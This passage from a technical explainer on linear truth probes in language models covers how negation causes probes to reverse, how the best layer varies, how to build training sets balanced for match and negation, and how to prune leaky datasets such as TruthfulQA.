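The handling of negation is probably only part of the reason for that lead. Logistic regression can use all 4,096 numbers in an activation, while the final classifier in TTPD takes only two numbers as input, so logistic regression has many more opportunities to learn something specific to the training topics.

A reader of the summary asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several others, in which case it might fail on French text, for example. Bürger replied that they could not rule out a mixture. The direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios and different final punctuation, but Bürger agreed that they would need many more such tests to be confident.

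In one such test, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes trained on statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when more conversation followed the lie. TTPD had the same problem, since handling polarity correctly doesn't help if the activation at the last token no longer contains much information about the statement. Ending every conversation with a fixed instruction to consider whether it contained lies helped a great deal. An instruction to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from making all the conversations end alike.

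### Is the model at fault, or the probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with Levinstein and Herrmann about why these probes fail. They argued that weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation, and that a simple probe finds the truth direction if the model has one.

Researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They repeated this on eight Llama models and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

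| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the choice of probe made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model matters. It also fits an earlier comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise*, in which one of the two researchers who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth probes seemed to generalize better in larger LLaMA-2 models.

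But 0.5 is a very low threshold. A probe with an AUROC of 0.52 counts as a success, although it is useless. Probes with AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.02 both count as failures, although the first barely separates true statements from false ones and the second separates them well but ranks them in reverse. The number of successful topics therefore shows roughly where t_G overtakes t_P, but little about how well the probes work.

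Testing a probe on the facts it was trained on also makes reversal more likely. If the probe has partly memorized that "Krasnodar" and "Russia" go with the label "true", it will still label the statement "true" when a "not" comes between them. Vicidomini tested on facts that were not in the training data and still found a reversal, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison for two reasons. First, a method designed for two directions should gain little in a capable model, where the affirmative and general truth directions converge, and this follows from their results. Second, TTPD's outputs on BoolQ looked much like those of the difference of class means. This reason is weaker than it seems, because they trained both probes on affirmative and negated statements. If the two polarities are balanced, the difference of means cancels t_P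 on such data, so the theory of two directions predicts that the outputs will be similar.

Their tests on more complex material also do not bear on the failure under negation, because the training data again contained both affirmative and negated statements. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred to statements joined by "and" and by "or", although "or" was harder on three of the topics. They also transferred to questions with answers attached. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Including wrong answers in the prompt's worked examples hardly affected them.

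Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.29% were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were right. It therefore kept 93% of the right answers and discarded only about 35% of the wrong ones.

They also trained the probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, to check that the probes were not creating the truth direction themselves. On statements about animals, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This rules out the possibility that the probes would work on any network, but it does not show whether they detect truth or match in the trained model, since either would produce a perfect score on affirmative statements.

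A failed transfer also does not show that a model's activations lack information about the truth of negated statements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. Probes could read the truth of statements almost perfectly from every model, with and without negation. Several base models still judged negated statements poorly in their own answers, and the further training corrected this.

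A model can therefore mishandle negation in its answers even when its activations clearly distinguish true negated statements from false ones. Laubrock's probes used activations from the end of a prompt that asked for a judgment, where truth may be easier to detect than at the end of a bare statement. Testing whether a weak model has this information requires training a probe on negated statements too, but Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmative ones in their negation test.

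### The answer changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues, like Bao and colleagues, probed a single layer of each model, or close to it, in all their experiments. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,594 affirmative statements about cities and as many negated ones.

Probes trained on the affirmative statements were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On the negated statements, the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers of the same model transferred well to the negated statements.

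Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in activations related to truth lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions:

| Layer | General direction, t_G | Flipping direction, t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than t_P | declining |

We would expect this from the formula for the probe's score. At layer 7, t_P is much stronger than t_G, and the probe reverses. By layer 16, t_G is stronger and the probe transfers. Around layer 12 the two are equal, so a probe trained on affirmative statements could either transfer or reverse. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruct version at layer 13, which may be why they succeeded on four topics and failed on two.

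Bürger and colleagues had also probed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. That seems right, but the correction is smaller than it sounds, because the equation still describes each layer and only the lengths of the two vectors change. "Universal" in the title of Bürger and colleagues' paper meant that the structure appears in different models, and they never showed that its proportions were the same at every depth.

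If the two directions are roughly at right angles, together they account for about half of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12. The rest must lie along other directions, perhaps ones specific to a topic.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements detects whether the city and country match. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing surface features, mainly the polarity of the sentence, but this can't be quite right for such a probe because the polarity of its training statements never varies. The probe can score well on cities it has not seen only if the model has connected, for example, Krasnodar with Russia, and word counts don't contain that connection. A better description is that the early layers have linked the city to the country but have not yet applied the "not". The link need not amount to a belief about geography, since it could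 reflect how often the two names occur together in text.

The transition seems to come later in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, match still dominated about halfway through the layers. Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs of true and false statements and computed the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest, without using labels for which pairs were negated. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so a search for truth based on the strongest contrast between true and false statements would have found match instead.

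This complicates Bao and colleagues' conclusion about weak models, because they probed Llama-2-7B only at layer 12 or 13 of 32. A model that applies negation only after those layers would fail their test just like one that never applies it, and only probes on later layers could distinguish the two.

### Choosing a layer

Accuracy on affirmative statements is a poor guide to choosing a layer, because it is nearly perfect both in layers where the probe transfers to negated statements and in layers where its predictions reverse on them. Vicidomini's reversed direction came from layer 14, which had been selected for its performance on affirmative statements.

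Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues chose their layers by a ratio of variances:

R = (|μ_true − μ|² + |μ_false − μ|²) / (Var_true + Var_false).

The numerator measures how far the average activations of true and false statements are from the overall average μ, and the denominator measures how much activations vary within each class. On affirmative statements alone, the numerator depends on t_G + t_P, so the ratio increases with separation by match as much as by truth. On equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P drops out of the numerator and adds to the denominator, which is an improvement. But variation in topic can easily outweigh t_P in the denominator, and Bao and colleagues, using the ratio on mixed statements, still chose layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, where match is as strong as truth.

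Testing the probe on each layer directly is more reliable. This means computing the AUROC separately for affirmative and negated statements, using facts that are in neither the training set nor the final test set. The best layer is the one where the lower of the two AUROCs is highest. By this criterion, a layer where the probe has 0.93 on both ranks above one where it has 0.99 on affirmative statements and 0.05 on negated ones.

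Training on both polarities makes the choice of layer less critical, because t_P cancels at every layer. Some layers still work better than others. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general direction is weak, so other variation in the activations more easily disrupts a probe that has to rely on it.

The best layer for negation may be the wrong one for other tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that the variance ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, and that truth became readable at much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. At layer 25, probes trained on affirmative city statements transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but much worse to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city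 lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without this prompt. Probes trained on bare statements then did much worse at certain layers, on both affirmative and negated statements. Researchers therefore have to choose the layer using the same prompt they will use with the probe.

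## Building a balanced training set

A balanced training set for a truth probe has as many true items as false ones for every combination of wording features that might leak the label. For statements, this means including equal numbers of each combination of match and negation. Questions add two more features, the question's form and whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

The recipe below is for truth labels, because the dataset builder chooses the items. Correctness labels depend on the probed model's answers, so the builder can only equalize the counts afterwards by dropping items.

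### Crossing match with negation

Each fact gives four statements, like the four about Paris, which combine a match or mismatch with the presence or absence of "not". A hundred facts give 400 statements, 100 of each kind. A statement is true if it has a match or a "not", but not both, so truth is the exclusive-or of match and negation.

Write m for match and p for polarity, coded as +1 and −1 as before, so that truth is τ = m·p. With four equal cells, m and p both average zero, and since m·m and p·p are always 1,

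average of τ·m = average of p = 0,

average of τ·p = average of m = 0.

Truth is therefore uncorrelated with match and with negation. A logistic regression that receives only these two features minimizes the loss

L = average of log(1 + e^(−τ(w₁m + w₂p + c))).

When both weights and the constant are zero, the slope of L with respect to w₁ is −½ times the average of τ·m, which is zero. The slopes for w₂ and c are also zero. L is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so training ends with zero weight on both features and a probability of 0.5 for every statement.

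A probe trained on real activations may still give negation some weight, which isn't necessarily a shortcut. Suppose "not" lowers every statement's reading along the truth direction by the same amount. Logistic regression can correct for this by learning a weight on negation that adds the amount back. The difference of class means can't, because negation cancels out of it when the data are balanced. It may therefore rank true statements above false ones perfectly within each polarity, but need a different cut-off for each polarity.

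### An 800-item set of questions

Adding question form (polar or open) to negation and truth value doubles the number of cells from four to eight. With 100 items per cell, the set has 800 items. The table shows which items one fact can contribute and how many of each kind the full set needs.

| Question | True answer | False answer | Items with each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Paris is in France? | Yes | No | 50 |
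| Is it true that Paris is in Spain? | No | Yes | 50 |
| Is it true that Paris is not in France? | No | Yes | 50 |
| Is it true that Paris is not in Spain? | Yes | No | 50 |
| Which country is Paris in? | France | Spain | 100 |
| Which country is Paris not in? | Spain | France | 100 |

The polar questions begin with "Is it true that" because English speakers disagree about what "no" means in reply to "Is Paris not in Spain?" The 200 true polar items are split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, and so are the 200 false ones. The answer word therefore doesn't predict truth, either alone or together with negation.

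The wrong countries need to be chosen as carefully as the negations. If Spain appears only as a wrong answer, a classifier can learn that from the text. Marks and Tegmark drew each city's wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country was a right answer, so that statements ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. This balances the countries on average. Swapping countries between paired cities balances them exactly. If Paris is paired with Madrid, each city gets the other's country as its wrong answer, so France and Spain are each right as often as they are wrong, with and without "not".

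The polar items need 50 facts with eight items each, and the open items need another 100 facts with four each. All the items about a fact, and about the fact it swaps countries with, go into the same fold. The 800 items divide into five folds of 160, each with 10 polar facts and 20 open facts, and every fold has the same balance as the whole set.

This design guarantees that a classifier scores exactly 50% if it ignores the city, the country, the negation or, in polar items, the answer word. For every item, the same fold contains a partner that differs only in the ignored feature and has the opposite label. The classifier gives both items the same label, so it gets one right and the other wrong. A text-only baseline that counts whole words can't use the held-out cities, because they don't appear in its training data. If it doesn't score 50% on the held-out folds, the dataset or the split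 contains a mistake.

A random split into training and held-out portions would undo some of this balance. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reported some probe accuracies well below 50% on a balanced dataset and suggested a cause in the comments. If statements containing "India" are true half the time overall but happen to be true more often in the training portion, they must be true less often in the held-out portion. A probe that learns the accidental pattern will then do worse than guessing.

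The three datasets in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* have nearly equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements. The one about cities has 1,392 true and 1,358 false affirmative statements, and 1,376 true and 1,374 false negated ones. The one about medicines is the least even. Of its true statements, 48.6% are negated, compared with 51.8% of its false ones, so labeling every negated statement false and every other statement true would be right 51.6% of the time. Ordinary probes trained on these datasets still transferred poorly from one topic to another, so balancing negation isn't enough to make a probe general. Part of the reason for the poor transfer may be that the test also included statements about invented things, which the probes had to recognize as neither true nor false.

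### Rules that still get three cells out of four

Although logistic regression learns nothing from match and negation alone, some linear rules on those two features do better than chance. The rule "true if the statement has a match and no *not*" is right about every statement except the true negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain". It gets three of the four cells right, or 75%, and no linear rule can get all four. A probe could therefore reach 75% accuracy on a balanced set by using match and negation separately, even if the model had never combined them into a truth value, so an accuracy of 70% is not evidence that the probe has found one.

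AUROC is much less vulnerable to this. Any weighted sum of match and negation gives the two kinds of true statement opposite scores, s and −s, and the two kinds of false statement also get scores opposite to each other. One kind of true statement therefore outranks false statements exactly as often as the other kind is outranked by them, so the AUROC is always 0.5. The 75% comes entirely from choosing a cut-off that classifies three of the four cells correctly.

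In the polar items, truth is the product of three features: match, negation and the answer word. The best linear rule on those three again reaches 75%, by classifying six of the eight combinations correctly. Its AUROC can be as high as 9/16, or about 0.56. A probe should exceed these values by more than the margin of error. Accuracy in each cell is also informative. A probe with 98%, 97%, 96% and 9% has the same average as one with 75% in every cell, but it has probably learned a shortcut that fails in one cell.

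A nonlinear probe has no such ceiling. The sum m + p is +2 or −2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, so its absolute value separates them perfectly, and a neural network probe with two hidden units can compute it. If the probe can extract match and negation from the activations, it can compute the truth value from them, so a score of 100% would not show that the model had computed it. This is a good reason to use linear probes on crossed data.

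### A mirrored dataset that cancelled "not"

Niven and Kao tested how much of a model's success remains after this kind of balancing. The task they studied, from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

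In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) report that BERT's best run reached 77% accuracy, three points below the average for people without training. The word "not" occurred in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those cases. Always choosing that warrant, and guessing on the other examples, would therefore score about 57%. But BERT reached 71% when it saw only the warrants, so it must have used many other cues. In the test set, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time.

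They balanced all the warrant cues at once. Each wrong warrant in this dataset supports the opposite of the claim, so they added a mirrored copy of every example, with the claim negated and the right and wrong warrants swapped. Every word then appears in right warrants as often as in wrong ones. BERT, trained on the original examples and tested on the mirrored set, averaged 50% accuracy and never exceeded 53%.

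Crossing match with negation does the same for the cities and countries in a truth dataset.

Mirroring does not remove cues that depend on combinations of words, however. Suppose the original claims are all affirmative and the warrant with "not" is right 61% of the time. In the copies, where the claim is negated, the same warrant is right 39% of the time. A model that picks the warrant with "not" after an affirmative claim and the other warrant after a negated claim is still right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao found that BERT beat chance when trained on mirrored data, and they attributed this to patterns involving both the claim and the warrant. In their main test, they avoided the problem by using different data for training and testing.

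Weaker learners may not benefit from mirrored data. The neural networks in the paper that introduced the task had already been trained with opposing claims, and they did no better than guessing. The paper suggests that the claims were worded too similarly for the networks to tell apart. For a truth probe, chance performance on a balanced set can be the correct result if the chosen layer does not yet represent how "not" affects the statement.

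### When the activations already contain the combination

The post by Marks casts doubt on an assumption behind the argument for linear probes, that a probe can read an exclusive-or only if the model has computed it for some purpose. The researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that when a linear probe can read two features from a model, it can often also read their exclusive-or, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it.

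The experiment used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, and statements about cities with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" before both the affirmative and negated versions of half the facts, and "Bob:" before both versions of the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on layer 14 to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a feature with no apparent use for predicting text. The probes' accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect on this and every other exclusive-or Marks tried, and Marks conceded the point to Shah.

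A linear probe therefore does not necessarily read something the model treats as a unit. It could in principle exploit a combination of two words, like the claim and warrant cues in Niven and Kao's task.

It is unclear how general the result is. One commenter tried something similar on another model and could read the separate features with over 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. Another pointed out that a simple "or" already gives 75%, because it agrees with exclusive-or in three of the four cells. A further comment uses a theorem by Forster to show that making every exclusive-or of n features linearly readable takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features, and the model surely represents far more.

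The finding has a more practical consequence for building training sets. Let f be any wording feature, coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and suppose that an activation is

a = μ + τ·t + f·v + τ·f·u.

The vector t encodes truth, v encodes the feature, and u encodes their exclusive-or. If f_T and f_F are the averages of f over the true and false items, the difference of class means is

w = 2t + (f_T − f_F)·v + (f_T + f_F)·u.

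The middle term is the familiar leak, and it vanishes when the feature is equally common in both classes. The last term vanishes only if the feature also occurs in exactly half of the items. If the feature never varies in the training data, it leaks nothing, but the u term keeps its full size and the probe fails when the feature changes. The best-known case is training on affirmative statements alone, where u is the direction that encodes match.

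Negation should be equally common among true and false items, and about half the items in each class should be negated. If nine in ten statements in both classes contain "not", the probe contains a large match component with the wrong sign for affirmative statements. In Vicidomini's small Qwen model, the match direction was about 1.6 times as long as the general truth direction. If the two are at right angles, a difference-of-means probe trained on that set would rank affirmative statements in reverse, but it would rank both polarities correctly if between about 30% and 70% of the set were negated. An even split is safest, but small deviations do little harm.

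Marks found the general problem alarming because it seems to require training data that vary in every feature the model represents. Crossing 20 two-valued features with the label would take about two million cells. But canceling v and u takes only two equalities per feature, or 40 for 20 features. Assigning the minor features at random comes close to satisfying all these equalities, including those for combinations of features. In a set of 800 items, the average of a feature assigned this way typically differs from zero by about 0.035.

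Most of the u terms are probably small. In Marks's data, negation and the speaker's name lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onward. A probe trained to tell true from false on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. Researchers can use the same test to find which features need exact balance, by training a probe on items with a feature and testing it on items without it. If the score drops, the feature needs to be crossed with the label.

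### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on one kind of statement with probes trained on the same statements plus their opposites. Adding negated statements about cities raised the average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also raised average accuracy, although the other datasets aren't about numbers. This suggests that training on opposites cancels something more general than the word "not".

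The results were mixed when they used the probes to change the model's behavior. They shifted the activations of statements about Spanish words along each probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model's verdict. A value of 0 means no effect. A value of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. The figures are for the difference of class means:

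| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Adding opposite statements to the training set helped for cities in both sizes of LLaMA-2. For size comparisons, it made the 13B probe much less effective and left the 70B probe about as effective as before. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising because the probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more accurate.

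One possible explanation is that the smaller model had little general truth signal for comparisons. In plots of its activations, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. If the directions are opposite, combining the two sets cancels most of the difference between the class means. The remaining difference vector may classify well, but it is short, and the experiment shifted activations by an amount that depends on its length. If this explanation is right, balancing removed a feature that affected the model's verdict but did not represent truth.

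More balance did not always produce a better classifier either. On the 70B model, the difference-of-means probe did poorly when trained on statements about cities and their negations, even though it did well when trained on both kinds of size comparison. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the poor result.

### Separating truth from likelihood

Negated statements also help to separate truth from how probable the text is, which a model tracks whether or not it tracks truth. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark found between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B were even stronger for Spanish words than for cities:

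| Topic | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements about Spanish words could do very well by detecting likely text. If we pool the two polarities, and likelihood has the same average and spread in both, each dataset's correlation is the average of its row, which is 0.11 for cities and 0.03 for Spanish words. Negated statements tend to be less probable, so real pooled figures will differ somewhat. They are easy to compute for any dataset because the probed model supplies the probabilities.

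To test likelihood directly, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset in which truth plays no part. It contains 10,000 texts generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these apart were accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements, as the correlation of 0.95 would predict. They did worse than guessing on datasets where true statements are less likely than false ones. Truth probes trained on cities and their negations don't fail this way, so they must use something besides likelihood.

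The likelihood direction was nevertheless good at changing the model's verdicts. In the 13B model, the difference of means between likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70 for switching the verdict from false to true, close to the 0.77 for the probe trained on cities. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the affirmative Spanish statements they tested. Steering on negated statements would distinguish the two much better.

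### A four-set probe on Qwen3-32B

A crossed training set can be small. *Social Priors* used a truth probe to check what fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B had come to believe about the people who use AI. It trained the probe on four sets of 354 statements, which covered cities and Spanish words, each with and without negation. The probe was the general truth direction found with Bürger and colleagues' method from layer 49 activations.

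The probe's AUROC was 1.0 among affirmative statements and also among negated ones, so it had not learned match. The median AUROC over the fine-tuned copies was 0.96 on held-out statements.

That result is less impressive when false alarms must be rare. With a cut-off that accepted 1% of the false statements as true, the probe recognized a median of only 50% of the true ones. At 5%, it recognized 76%. The held-out statements also came from the same two domains as the training data.

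The claims about AI users were a harder test because nothing in the training sets resembled them. Each copy had learned from documents that described users as having one main motive, such as helping or exploiting others. If the probe tracks truth, negating the claim a copy had learned should lower that claim's score, and negating claims about the other motives should raise theirs. This happened in all 12 copies where the test applied. A probe that detected only a match between claim and documents would not have shown this pattern, because adding "not" leaves the match unchanged.

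### How far to balance

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between the label and a simple feature, such as a single word, is spurious, because no word determines the answer without its context. By this standard, a dataset is suspect if any word correlates with a label.

The standard becomes harder to meet as a dataset grows. Suppose each occurrence of a word has a 53% chance of being in a true statement. Among 100 occurrences, chance alone moves the share by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to hide the 3-point lean. Among 10,000, chance moves it by only half a point, so the lean is easy to detect. Gardner and colleagues therefore expect larger datasets to contain more detectable leaks, and a sample of about a quarter of one dataset did contain far fewer.

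Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe an arms race in which researchers rebalance datasets while models get better at finding the spurious correlations that remain. They doubt that researchers can win it by balancing, and suggest reconsidering whether to build large training sets at all. They also cite Eisenstein's conclusion that identifying which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the subject.

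Balancing also has a logical limit, because the complete text of a statement determines whether it is true. A dataset that balanced every combination of words would contain nothing to learn. It is hard to say where balancing should stop in natural text, but easy in the 800-item set. There, no single feature predicts the label, and neither does any combination that leaves out the city, the country, the negation or the answer word. To predict the label, a classifier has to use the link between a city and a country, such as Paris and France, and the effect of the other words on it. It can't use that link on new cities without knowing where they are. The probe also needs only a few hundred items, so following the advice against large training sets does it little harm.

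Balancing can lower a score by removing a shortcut, which need not count against it. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports such a shortcut in ProofWriter, one of the logic-puzzle datasets it examines. Each ProofWriter problem gives a list of facts and rules, and the task is to decide whether a further sentence follows from them or contradicts them. In the test set, this sentence is negated in 96% of the contradictions but in only 7% of the cases where it follows, so a rule that looks only for negation scores 94.5%. In the training data, the gap between the two shares is 90 percentage points.

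They balanced negation in their own training mixture, where the gap was 0.13, rather than in ProofWriter. When they trained a small Qwen model on the balanced mixture, its score on ProofWriter's test fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and they kept the original mixture. The fall came from the 378 test problems on which the negation rule gives the right answer, where accuracy dropped by 0.04. On the 22 problems where the rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 0.07. A model that relies less on the rule can therefore score lower on a test where the rule usually works. With equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the balanced mixture would have scored slightly higher than the original, though 22 problems are too few to be sure.

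Juran and colleagues also balanced a rival training set, in which the gap had been 0.28, but this did not help. The model trained on it scored 0.930 on ProofWriter, compared with 0.935 before, and did no better on the problems where negation misleads. The imbalance in that training set was evidently not what made the model follow negation. The model may have learned the habit in earlier training, in which case balancing the new data would not remove it. A truth probe faces a similar risk if the model itself treats negated sentences as doubtful.

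The strongest argument for balancing in this study is that unequal leaks can distort a comparison between training sets. Juran and colleagues first found that training on problems with longer unavoidable proofs improved accuracy on one test by 0.11. But longer proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction, so negation predicted the label better in that training set (a gap of 0.34) than in the comparison set (0.13). They then rebuilt both sets with half of the examples negated for every label and proof length, and over 14 training runs they found no clear difference on any of the eight tests. Any comparison of probes trained on two datasets can mislead in the same way, so the datasets need the same balance even when neither has a large leak.

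When people write the statements, they cannot balance every word exactly, but the dataset's maker can still fix the counts of the main features by choosing each item's polarity, truth label and question form before anyone writes it. Gardner and colleagues also suggest giving writers randomly chosen words to include, or prompting them with pictures instead of text, so that fewer word choices depend on the writers' habits.

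## Repairing a dataset that already leaks

Someone who must use an existing dataset and can't write new items for it can drop or reweight items until the wording no longer predicts the label. They can instead keep every item and correct the activations before training the probe. TruthfulQA's leak is hard to remove by dropping items because it comes from the dataset's focus on popular misconceptions, which the true answers often deny.

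### Six features of an answer

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) audited the current version of TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. It reduced every answer to six numbers: the count of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, how much it hedges ("probably", "often"), the word count, how long the words are, and how often they repeat.

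A logistic regression on these six numbers has no access to the question or the facts, but it still classified answers as true or false with an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUROC of 0.715. Both answers to a question were always in the same fold. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowered it only to 0.707.

Three words carry most of the leak:

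| Word | True answers containing it | False answers containing it |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |
| cannot | 13 | 10 |
| never | 7 | 6 |

The word "no" occurs in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, so a rule based on it alone is right 59% of the time. Adding 13 less obvious negations to the list, such as "without" and "fails", changed the AUROC by less than 0.0002. In FEVER, by contrast, phrases such as "failed to" were among the strongest clues to the label.

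The same six features give very different results on HaluEval QA, a set of correct and made-up answers. The AUROC was 0.973, because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length features, it was 0.544. Balancing negation in that dataset would remove almost none of the leak, so the audit has to come before the repair.

### Pruning pair by pair

Namjoo and colleagues repair a dataset by removing the pairs that contribute most to the leak. Their algorithm works as follows:

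1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation over the answers still in the set.
2. For each pair i and feature f, compute Δ(i, f), the true answer's value minus the false answer's.
3. Average these differences over all pairs to get the general trend, Δ̄(f), and fit the logistic regression to get a weight β(f) for each feature.
4. Give each pair the score

   b(i) = sum of |β(f)| · |Δ(i, f)| over the features f for which Δ(i, f) and Δ̄(f) have the same sign.

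5. Remove the pair with the highest score and start again from step 1, until the cross-validated AUROC is at most 0.53.
6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUROC above 0.53. Repeat until no more fit.

Suppose that true answers contain more negation and are slightly longer on average, and that the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.1 for length. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation and half a standard deviation shorter. The pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because length adds to the score only when the true answer is longer. In another pair, the true answer is two standard deviations lower on negation and one standard deviation longer, so the score is only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The algorithm removes the first pair early and keeps the second, which helps to offset the leak.

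On TruthfulQA, the algorithm removed 403 pairs and then restored 89, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. On those 476, the six features had an AUROC of 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557) and an accuracy of 52.2%. Refitting after every removal was necessary, because scoring all pairs once and removing them in that order never brought the AUROC below 0.583.

The algorithm doesn't find the largest possible set. With a limit of 0.56 it kept 536 pairs, but with the looser limit of 0.57 it kept only 497, even though the 536 pairs also met that limit. Running it with several limits is therefore worthwhile.

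Pruning also removes a larger share of some topics than others. It kept 1 of 10 politics questions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category and all 11 in a category about location. A probe trained on the pruned set therefore learns from a different mix of subjects than the original set contained.

The 0.528 figure is a favorable estimate because the algorithm used the same audit to choose which pairs to keep. The audit also covers only six features of the answer. Negation combined with question form could still predict truth, for instance if "no" tends to appear in true answers to polar questions and false answers to open ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that an audit without the questions can miss such patterns. A cross-table of question form and negation in the pruned set would reveal this one.

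### AFLite, an older filter

AFLite can remove leaks that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't need a list of features. It represents each item by an embedding from a language model, trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes the items that these classifiers most often get right when the items are held out of training. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite for a set of sentence puzzles, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied it more widely.

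For TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues used 64 classifiers and removed 10 pairs per round. They then applied their six-feature audit to sets of equal size:

| Pairs kept | Their pruning | AFLite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.519 | 0.586 | 0.710 |
| 476 | 0.528 | 0.603 | 0.715 |
| 588 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.713 |

The comparison favors their own method because it directly minimizes the quantity in the table. AFLite may have removed other leaks that the six features don't measure.

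For truth data, AFLite has a more serious drawback. A language model's embeddings may encode knowledge as well as wording, so an item can be easy to classify because the model knows the fact. Removing such items leaves facts the model is unsure about, which are poor training data for a truth probe. Filtering on six counts of surface features can't cause this problem. AFLite can also use up data before filtering starts. To get suitable embeddings, *WinoGrande* trained a model on 6,000 of its 53,000 items and then discarded those items.

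### A test with the cues reversed

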